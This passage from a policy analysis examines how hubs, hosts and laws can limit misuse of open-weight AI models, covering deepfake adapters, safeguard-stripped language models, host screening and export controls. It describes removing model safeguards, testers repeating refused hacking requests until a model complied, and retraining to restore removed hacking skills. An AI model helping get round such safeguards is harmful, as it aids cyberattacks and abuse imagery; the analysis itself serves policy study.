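None of these studies measures how much abuse the removals prevented. Researchers would need to compare the number of images people made with an estimate of how many they would have made if the models had stayed on Civitai, but people make most of these images on private computers. Civitai and Hugging Face could at least compare downloads of the same adapters before and after the ban, though this would miss the archive's users.

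The closest thing to a measurement is a study of the closure of MrDeepfakes, a site for fake pornographic videos that shut down on 5 May 2025 after losing a supplier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether activity fell on three other sites where people share such material: the same section of 4chan and two unnamed forums. For each site, they used its other pornographic categories to estimate how many posts would have appeared in the following weeks without the closure.

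Activity rose above the estimate on both forums and the 4chan section. The first forum received about 737 more posts a week than expected in its section for fakes, and the second received about 103 more in its AI category. The second forum's categories for faked images and for celebrities showed no clear change. The 4chan section received about 3,294 more posts a week than expected, and 86% of a sample of its threads began with a request for an AI fake.

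It is hard to tell what caused the increases. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act a week before MrDeepfakes closed, and the researchers treat the two as one event because they cannot separate the effects. Activity on the first forum had already begun to climb in March. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April, which makes the comparison there less reliable. Civitai also changed its rules during the same weeks. If AI tools were improving, fakes would have grown faster than other pornography anyway.

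The results make it unlikely that the closure and the new law together caused a large, immediate fall in the sharing of fakes on these sites. They are weaker evidence about the effect of deleting models, because MrDeepfakes was mainly a place to share finished videos. Its users could post on another forum in minutes, but anyone who lost an adapter had to find another copy or make a new one.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that this kind of inconvenience reduces harm even when people can get round it. Their best evidence comes from three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The developer filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, but apparently not for the versions before and after. On Civitai, the researchers found 37,075 models for sexual content based on version 1 and 19,015 based on the later SDXL, but only 186 based on version 2.

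People could have trained version 2 to make sexual images, but very few did. They had little reason to, because version 1 was still available and could make them without extra work. The comparison shows that a modest obstacle can steer thousands of people towards an easier option, but not how many would have given up without one.

### Language models without safeguards

The models that Civitai banned carried the names of the people they imitated. A language model that no longer refuses harmful requests has no such obvious victim, and people may want one for research, fiction or security testing. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. ThreatDown, a security company, counted 75 new ones in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026.

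These models make up only about 0.2% of the 3 million on the site, and some aren't very useful because removing safeguards can damage a model's other abilities. But a count of tags misses any model whose publisher didn't mention the change.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. How the policy applies to a model that will answer any question, including questions about those things, is much less clear. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how this removal works, felt torn about whether hubs should allow these models.

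In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same publisher's other models stayed up, including an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro and another copy of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Another publisher still offered a version of GLM-5.3 that it described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and said it had tested the model by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others.

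One removal is not enough evidence to infer a policy. If Hugging Face is judging models by how publishers advertise them, a small staff can apply that test quickly without cutting off people with legitimate uses. But the publisher of a deleted model can upload it again under a more neutral name, and it would be as capable and as compliant with harmful requests as before. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request in a separate set.

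But it might change who finds the model. Someone with little skill who searches for "cyberattack" is more likely to find a model advertised for that purpose.

### Who is affected by a removal

Before May 2025, a Civitai user could click on "Celebrity" and browse thousands of adapters, with sample pictures and download counts. Now that user has to know that an archive exists, or pick the right file out of a Hugging Face repository with no description. Many people who were only curious may not find the adapters.

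On 4chan, however, a casual user doesn't have to find a model, because other users make fakes on request. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests for fakes in 41 days, at least 22.6% of which were answered. A group of 61 regular contributors produced a fifth of all the fakes, and 17 of them also taught other users how to make fakes. These contributors are skilled and committed, so they are the least likely to give up when a model disappears from a hub, and each can serve hundreds of other users.

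Civitai's ban also protected private individuals less than celebrities. About 56% of the fakes on 4chan depicted people who were not public figures, and requesters often described them as people they knew. Newer tools can make a fake from one photograph, without an adapter trained on that person. To make these fakes harder to produce, a hub would have to remove the general models and adapters for undressing or animating people, many of which don't refer to a specific person.

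Removal can also reduce what model makers earn, though much of that money already comes from other sites. Civitai's bounties paid only about $6 on average. Wang and colleagues found developers using their pages on hubs to advertise paid models and custom training on sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi. One operation that promoted itself through 668 models, mostly of fictional characters and pornography, had completed 914 commissions. A hub that deletes such pages takes away free advertising, and payment companies can pressure the sites where the sales happen. Neither measure does much about people who upload copies for free. To stop them, someone would have to persuade the companies that store the files to remove them, and many of the archived models are again stored by Hugging Face.

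## Which misuse could safety duties on hosts prevent?

Safety duties on hosts could prevent a good deal of casual misuse of the largest models. People who saved a copy of a deleted model still need a computer that can run it, and for the largest models most people need a host, which can check each request and close accounts. These duties would do little against a determined group. They would also delay access to any one dangerous ability by months at most, because models that run on a gaming computer soon gain the same ability.

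### What a host can do

A host has six main ways to limit misuse:

- **Identity checks.** It can ask customers to prove who they are before they use a model.
- **Misuse classifiers.** It can run programs that scan requests and answers for signs of harm.
- **Logs.** It can record which account sent which request, so that staff or police can investigate later.
- **Suspension.** It can close an account.
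- **Incident reports.** It can tell an authority, the model's developer or other hosts about serious misuse.
- **Refusal to serve a model.** It can decline to run a safeguard-removed copy, for example.

These measures work best together. Closing an account achieves little if the customer can open another under a false name. A classifier also can't easily tell a criminal from a security company, since both may ask for a program that attacks a known flaw in Linux. A host that knows its customers can let the security company carry on.

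Amazon and Google, which both host open models, already have much of the necessary technology. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined what the two companies' documentation offered in May 2026:

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Authenticated account for every customer | The same, plus a consent step for some advanced models |
| Logs | Audit logs | Audit logs, some of which need switching on |
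| Filters | A paid layer with adjustable settings | Four adjustable categories of harm, plus fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data |
| Volume limits | Adjustable quotas for each model and region | Adjustable quotas |

Requiring an authenticated account is a much weaker check than a bank makes, because the host can link requests to an account but may not know who is behind it. The adjustable filters also seem designed mainly to help customers protect their own users. A company that builds a chatbot on Bedrock may pay for filters to keep its users from seeing abuse, but someone who wants abusive output has no reason to buy them.

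Google's consent step covers closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Google has a separate tier of abuse monitoring for them. So a host can already apply stricter rules to its most capable models, and could do the same for an open model.

Two hosts can also run the same model with different protections. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights without one.

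The filter matters because K3 itself refuses few requests in this area. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart tested K3 together. CAISI reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or attack networks.

### How ready are the tools?

Ansari's study covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI models while they run. Six monitor use, seven help verify what a host reports, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates 15 of the 20 as "currently deployable", which means at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. These 15 include all seven enforcement mechanisms, such as access control, output filters and an off-switch. The 20 mechanisms don't include incident reporting to an authority.

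Several of the least developed mechanisms would let an outsider check a host's claims. One is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but the method is far too slow for the largest ones. For now, a regulator would have to rely mostly on a host's own records.

Ansari also compares each mechanism with 12 kinds of adversary, since a highly rated mechanism may still fail against an opponent. The 12 combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company running the model, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes it. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a state-level adversary that runs the model itself, because it can switch off the filters and falsify the logs. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rival governments, but less so for a duty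 on Amazon, where the main worry is the customers.

The results for skilled customers are more relevant here. Ansari finds that the tools are ready only if the host cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Output filters are adequate against two of the 12 adversaries, partly adequate against five and inadequate against the other five. Controls outside a model can survive fine-tuning that removes the safeguards inside it, so a host running such a model could still log requests and close accounts.

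Ansari alone made these ratings, and a second rater checked seven chosen at random. The two agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious about the other two. Both of those are among the 15 deployable mechanisms, so using the second rater's ratings would reduce the total to 13.

The evidence also comes from only four companies: Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. None is a small host specializing in cheap open models, where a customer Amazon refuses might well go next.

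### How much misuse would a duty prevent?

A simple formula shows what the answer depends on:

Harm prevented = *c* × *d* × (1 − *r*)

Here *c* is the share of misuse that passes through hosts covered by the duty, *d* is the share of that misuse they detect and block, and *r* is the share of blocked users who succeed by another route. The inputs below are illustrative, not measured:

- For casual users, with *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.3, the duty prevents 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39% of the harm.
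- For a determined group, with the same *c* and *d* but *r* = 0.95, it prevents 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05, or about 3%.

The difference comes entirely from what people do after a refusal. Suppose every host blocks 70% of harmful requests and hosts share no information. A casual user who tries one more host has a 30% chance of success, which matches the first example. Someone who tries eight more has a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸), which is close to the second example.

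Better detection at the first host hardly helps against such a group. Raising *d* to 0.9 while *r* stays at 0.95 increases the harm prevented only from 2.8% to 3.6%. But if every host blocks 90% of attempts, someone who tries eight more hosts has a 57% chance of getting through, and the duty prevents about 31% of the harm. A uniform duty could therefore prevent far more harm than an excellent programme at one company. Hosts could also reduce *r* by telling each other about customers they have suspended.

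This calculation assumes that each host's classifier makes different mistakes. If all hosts used the same classifier, they would all block a plainly worded request, but a disguised request that got past one would get past them all. The calculation also assumes that the group can only turn to another host. It could instead rent bare chips or run a smaller model on its own machines, which would raise *r* again.

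Both *c* and *d* would probably also be lower for a determined group than for casual users, because the group could choose an uncovered host from the start and spread its work over several accounts. Even 3% may therefore be an overestimate.

The formula also ignores differences in how much damage people do. If 1,000 casual users cause one unit of harm each and one determined group causes 1,000, the duty prevents 420 of the 2,000 units, or 21%. If the group causes 10,000 units, the duty prevents only about 6%. But the formula leaves out two benefits of the duty as well. Logs can help the police after an attack, and some people never try because they expect to be caught.

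### Which kinds of misuse need a host?

How much misuse passes through hosts depends on which model the misuse requires. People who make sexual deepfakes with an adapter can usually do it on a home computer, so a duty on hosts would miss most of them. If only a tenth of some misuse passed through covered hosts, the duty would prevent about 5% of the harm from casual users, assuming the same detection rate.

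Safety duties on hosts are better suited to preventing long automated attacks on computer networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, according to CAISI, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The simulation has no defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into.

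One attempted attack can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of that length costs $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are too low to deter anyone, but the attack requires a long series of requests, which gives a host many chances to notice it. Running a model of K3's size from a laptop's disk would be far too slow for this work.

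Open models can already help with attacks on widely used software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before most users receive the update, and that code gives clues about the flaws. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A customer who did this through a host would leave a payment record and suspicious requests, but a legitimate researcher would leave much the same evidence.

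Hosts are least able to stop misuse by someone who has only one dangerous question, because that person can phrase it to seem innocent or ask a small model running on their own computer.

### How long do hosts matter?

Safety duties on hosts of open models matter most after a large open model gains a new ability and before a model small enough for a home computer does. Usually, only a closed model has the ability at first, and its developer controls all use. Once a large open model has it too, most people who want to use it need a host. When a small enough model catches up, they no longer need one.

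In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. GLM-5.2 matched, on short tasks, a closed model released four months earlier and, on simulated networks, one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test on. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

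Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best closed models of 6 to 12 months before. This is its latest estimate for home computers.

Subtracting one lag from the other gives a rough length for the middle stage. If a large open model takes four months to catch up and a small one takes 12, hosts matter for eight months. If the large one takes seven months and the small one takes six, there is no middle stage.

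Other estimates of the first lag differ. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports Epoch AI's own October 2026 estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch found an average lag of four months in early 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a different index of general ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights.

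| Estimate | Ability | Lag of large open models | Time until home computers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 0 to 8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 0 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | 2 to 8 months |
| Raschka, K3.1 Pro in November 2026 | General | About 2 months | 4 to 10 months |

The last column combines each estimate with Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months for home computers. That range is more than a year old and measures general ability, so the results for hacking are especially uncertain. Epoch also warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, which would make their real lag longer. Long network attacks may be harder for small models than the tests suggest, which would give hosts more time.

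The middle stage ends earlier for a well-funded group than for a teenager with a gaming computer, because the group can avoid hosts sooner. Many companies and criminal groups could afford a workstation or a rented server that can run GLM-5.3-Flash.

If large open models catch up with closed models faster while small ones take as long as before, hosts matter for longer. This does not improve safety, because the extra time comes from shortening the first stage, when the closed model's developer has complete control.

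A permanent duty on hosts would keep covering abilities that only the largest models have, even as older abilities reached home computers. The duty would therefore delay misuse of each ability. That delay is useful if defenders act on it, for instance by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools.

### Removing a dangerous skill before release

A developer can avoid some of these limits by changing the model before anyone downloads it. The change then applies on every host and every home computer, including those in countries with no rules for hosts.

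While training K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI found that the new model was becoming much better at attacking software. The company traced the improvement to security-related material in the training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version.

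The original K3 had scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Further training without the security material still raised the score by 47.7 points, about five-sixths of the full increase. Much of the skill needed to attack software seems to come from learning to program well, so a developer may not be able to remove it without making the model worse at programming.

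The formula gives a rough comparison with duties on hosts. Because the change is in the weights, *c* is 1 for anyone who uses K3.1 Pro. The released model fails at about 10% of the tasks that the unfiltered version could do, so the change could prevent at most 10%, even if nobody switched models. If 30% of those affected switched successfully, the figure would fall to 7%. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, which gives them a reason to switch.

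Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it doesn't extend what AI can do in an attack. It also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. These points are reasonable, but the comparison with closed models leaves out that a closed model's developer can ban an attacker, while Moonshot can't ban someone who runs K3.1 Pro privately.

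Filtering also limits a model equally for every user, whereas a host can give a known security company more help than it gives a stranger.

A developer that filters its model may also lose customers to one that doesn't. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety criteria. Hedlin wants these developers to find better ways to remove dangerous abilities and share the methods with China. The payments could offset the commercial cost of filtering. But if the criteria only required developers to remove certain data, a model as capable of hacking as K3.1 Pro might qualify.

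### Can someone put the skill back?

Filtering is probably more durable than refusal training, which anyone with the weights can often reverse easily, according to AISI. Sometimes users don't even need to reverse it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the requests until it complied. Repeating a request doesn't help if filtering kept the model from learning the information in the first place.

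But users can supply the information that filtering removes, as Casper and colleagues warned, so filtering should work best for specialised facts that are hard to find. It is less promising against hacking, because a strong programmer can learn from public examples, and an AI agent can read the same examples while it works.

Someone could also train K3.1 Pro on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. Moonshot compared versions trained with and without that material, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the lost 9.5 points this training would restore. Tinker charges $32 per million tokens for K3.1 Pro, so training an adapter on 500 million tokens would cost $16,000. A serious criminal group could afford that, although it would have to find suitable material and hide its purpose from the service.

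Few people may bother to retrain a model to restore abilities its developer removed while other models already do what they want, just as few people retrained Stable Diffusion 2 to make sexual images while version 1 was available. A hacker has little reason to spend $16,000 on retraining K3.1 Pro when V4.1-Flash already scores higher. How well a filter withstands retraining will matter much more if several leading developers remove the same abilities and attackers have no better open model to switch to.

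## Which of these intermediaries does the law reach?

Someone who spent $16,000 on an adapter to restore K3.1 Pro's hacking skills would probably break no EU or US law written for AI models. The service that trained the adapter and the host that ran it would have few legal duties to detect this. As of December 2026, the main laws that affect open-weight AI bind developers and the data centres that supply Chinese companies with computing power. China imposes the broadest duties on hosts, but only for services offered to the public there.

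### Developers and people who modify their models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, who are usually the developers. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce "systemic risks", including risks to cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

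Developers who use a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. K3.1 Pro very likely falls into that group. Training takes about six calculations per active weight for each token, so a model with 104 billion active weights passes 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens, and large models often train on more.

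The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to a Chinese business news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its provider to fix it or take it off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

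If the office ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could delete its own Hugging Face page and stop serving European customers, but other people's copies would stay where they were.

A person who modifies a model can become its provider and take on duties for the modified version. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If that figure is unknown, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other model.

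The Commission set a high limit so that ordinary fine-tuning would not create a new provider. However, the limit measures how much computation fine-tuning uses, not how dangerous the resulting model is. The $16,000 adapter for K3.1 Pro would take about 2 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 1/16,000 of the limit for a model with systemic risk. At Tinker's price, a customer would have to spend about $256 million to reach that limit.

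Cursor, by contrast, probably passed the limit with its coding model. If the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2, as Cursor said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base model's, or about nine times the limit. Cursor may therefore have a provider's duties in the EU, even though someone who strips the safeguards from a far more capable model has none.

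The United States has no comparable federal law, although the government reviews some models before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the government has not published the framework for these reviews, so it is unclear which models they cover. In August, the Japanese technology column *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (クラウド Watch, 2026) reported that the reviews did not cover open-weight models and called this a strange place to draw the line. The exclusion is odd because a review before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

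### What a hub must do when someone reports a model

A hub that only stores other people's models is not their provider under the AI Act. It does have duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, which treats it as a hosting service. (This includes any company that stores material for its users, so the term is broader than "host" in the sense of a company that runs models.)

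A hosting service must let anyone report illegal material, deal with each report promptly and carefully, and give the uploader reasons if it removes something. It isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. EU countries cannot require it to search everything it stores. Hugging Face could use hashes to look for copies of adapters that Civitai has banned, but this law would not require it to.

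These duties depend on whether the model itself is illegal under other laws. An adapter built to make sexual images of children could well be illegal. A version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards generally doesn't break EU law just by existing, so Hugging Face could read a report about it and leave the model up.

The two EU laws might work better together. If the AI Office ordered Moonshot to take K3.1 Pro off the European market, copies that other people had uploaded might count as illegal material. Anyone could then report them, and the hub would have to act or risk liability. Nobody has tried this, and an anonymous archive outside Europe could ignore the reports.

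The Digital Services Act has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably well below that threshold, although visitors without an account can count too.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act covers images and videos, including AI fakes, but not models. Suppose a woman finds an adapter that generates images of her, with three nude sample pictures on its page. If she makes a valid request, the hub must remove the pictures within 48 hours, but the Act lets it keep offering the adapter, which can make thousands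 more. Civitai goes further than the law requires by banning models of real people.

### Why hosts have fewer duties than developers

Under the AI Act, a host that sells access to someone else's unmodified model is usually not a provider of a general-purpose model, because it did not develop the model. The host must still obey the Act's prohibitions, such as the one on nudification tools. But the Act does not generally require it to verify customers, watch for hacking or tell other hosts about accounts it has closed. Services that fine-tune models for customers are in much the same position.

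*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that existing rules aren't equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass. The gap for hosts seems easier to close than most, because Amazon and Google already have the technology to screen requests and suspend customers.

China regulates hosts more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. A company in Shanghai that runs DeepSeek's weights for the public therefore has much the same duties as DeepSeek has for its own service:

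- It must stop illegal output when it finds it, adjust the model to prevent a repeat, and report the matter to the authorities.
- It must warn, restrict or cut off customers who use the service to break the law, and keep records.
- If the service could influence public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

Other Chinese rules require many online services to verify who their users are. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies that build a public service on someone else's model should choose one that is registered with the authorities. Since September 2025, new labelling rules have required app stores to ask whether an app generates AI content and to check its labels.

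China's generative AI measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Publishing weights on a hub such as ModelScope doesn't by itself seem to count as a public generation service either, so the rules mainly apply once somebody runs the model for others.

China's rules show that a government can give the developer's duties to every host of an open model. They are weaker evidence that doing so prevents hacking or other serious misuse, because much of their purpose is political censorship. They also do little outside China. An American host that runs Qwen for American customers has none of these duties.

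### What US export law can still control

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Recent US measures have involved model weights, access to running models, and chips.

The weights are the hardest to control once they are public, because US export law generally exempts published information. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on its control list for the first time, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The control covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

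Even that control no longer exists. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and it formally removed the category for weights on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The US government might have more power over an American developer before the developer publishes its weights. An essay in Lawfare describes weights as the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. But requiring a licence before publication could conflict with the right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. Such controls would not give the US government power over what Moonshot publishes from Beijing.

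The government has already restricted access to a running model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, use its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam. The department later eased the restriction.

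The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. BIS itself had long held that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting it, as long as they couldn't download it or receive any controlled technology.

Even if courts accepted such orders, the orders would be less effective for an open model. The department would have to send one to every American host of K3, and foreign hosts could keep serving the model. Like Anthropic, American hosts that had not already checked their customers' nationality could comply only by cutting off everyone.

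### The new rule on chips

Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy advanced American chips could rent them in other countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule to prevent such rentals, which took effect on 19 November.

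The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It doesn't classify rented access itself as an export. A later change in the chips' use can also require a licence, so sending them somewhere harmless first does not avoid the rule.

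The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. Centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The details may change, as BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

About 24 H100s are enough to run K3, so the limit allows more than thirty copies. The rule could make it much harder for Moonshot to train its next model or serve many customers itself, but it does very little to stop a criminal group from renting enough chips to run K3 for an afternoon. The rule also doesn't depend on which model the chips run, so an American host can offer K3 to American customers on thousands of them. A host that shares revenue with Moonshot might need legal advice on whether it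 is also providing computing power "for" Moonshot, but the rule seems aimed at Chinese companies' own use.

Cloud companies and data centres now have a reason to find out where their largest customers are headquartered. Morrison Foerster advises them to review their customer checks and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese companies from the rest.

A wider duty to identify customers has made little progress. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. No final rule appears to have followed, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal.

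Unlike the new chip rule, such a duty would have covered a foreign attacker who rents 24 chips for four hours. The attacker could have avoided it by using an American accomplice or a foreign cloud company, but either would have taken some effort.

Congress could go further than BIS has by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would give BIS clear authority over cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. The bill could also influence how BIS treats remote access to AI models, and so strengthen the legal basis for orders like the one to Anthropic.

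### Who would enforce a ban?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could enforce it. A government can't watch every home computer, so hubs, hosts and cloud companies would have to do most of the enforcement.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a general ban on open models but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

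A ban on one particularly dangerous model would keep ordinary businesses from using it. Hugging Face could delete the model within minutes, and Amazon would probably stop selling it. The ban would work less well against people who already had the files or were willing to look for them. GLM-5.3 had tens of thousands of downloads in its first eight days, and regulators would probably need longer than that to decide a model was too dangerous. A ban could still prevent much of the casual misuse of a model as large as K3, but for one that fits on a laptop, it would achieve little more than removal from Hugging Face does now.

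The Trump administration has considered restrictions based on a model's origin. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) reports that it was weighing three measures after K3's release, none of which appears to have taken effect:

| Measure | Who would have to enforce it | Likely effect on K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Moonshot to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Companies that sell American technology | Moonshot would find it harder to buy chips and software |
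| Sanctions on Moonshot | Hosts, banks and anyone else who deals with the company | Amazon would probably have to end its revenue-sharing agreement |
| An order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models | Hosts and clouds | Large American hosts would probably drop the model |

The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, so the first measure wouldn't obviously stop anyone from downloading the company's published files. SiliconANGLE read an earlier plan to list Chinese AI labs more broadly, reporting that it would have effectively banned American companies from using the labs' models without a licence. Even if that reading is too broad, companies might avoid K3 out of caution, as many avoided Tornado Cash when it was unclear what the sanctions required.

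The liability order would affect hosts most directly. It would make them drop K3 regardless of how their customers used it, but let them run an equally capable American model without any checks. It is therefore poorly targeted as a safety measure, though it might serve the administration's other goal of punishing Moonshot for allegedly copying American models.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Sharma. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Some signatories earn money from open models by selling chips or hosting.

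Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise recommends dropping export controls that miss their aims and focusing instead on the companies that provide access to models. That approach fits the evidence on large models better than a ban on files does, but neither US nor EU law yet gives those companies clear duties.

A restriction from Beijing could have more effect on future models than an American ban, because it would apply before the first copy left the developer. Chinese officials were reportedly considering export controls on the weights of the country's most advanced models, according to both Sharma and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Moonshot would have to comply by withholding its weights, and ModelScope by limiting downloads to China. K3 and every other model already released would remain available. Uren suspects that the Chinese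 government won't tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards for long.

### Buying rules and a safe harbour

The US Congress has so far restricted Chinese models through the government's own purchasing. A defence law from December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and other restrictions apply to federal contracts. Sharma attributes this approach to doubts about whether a ban on downloads would be legal.

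Government agencies and their contractors must enforce these rules, which is fairly easy because they control their own computers. The order requiring federal agencies to adopt DMARC for email succeeded for a similar reason. Procurement limits may protect government data, but they don't stop an outsider from misusing DeepSeek. The limits could do more for safety if agencies bought only from hosts that verified customers and screened requests across their whole business. A large host might accept that condition to keep its government contracts, but a small host with no such contracts could ignore it.

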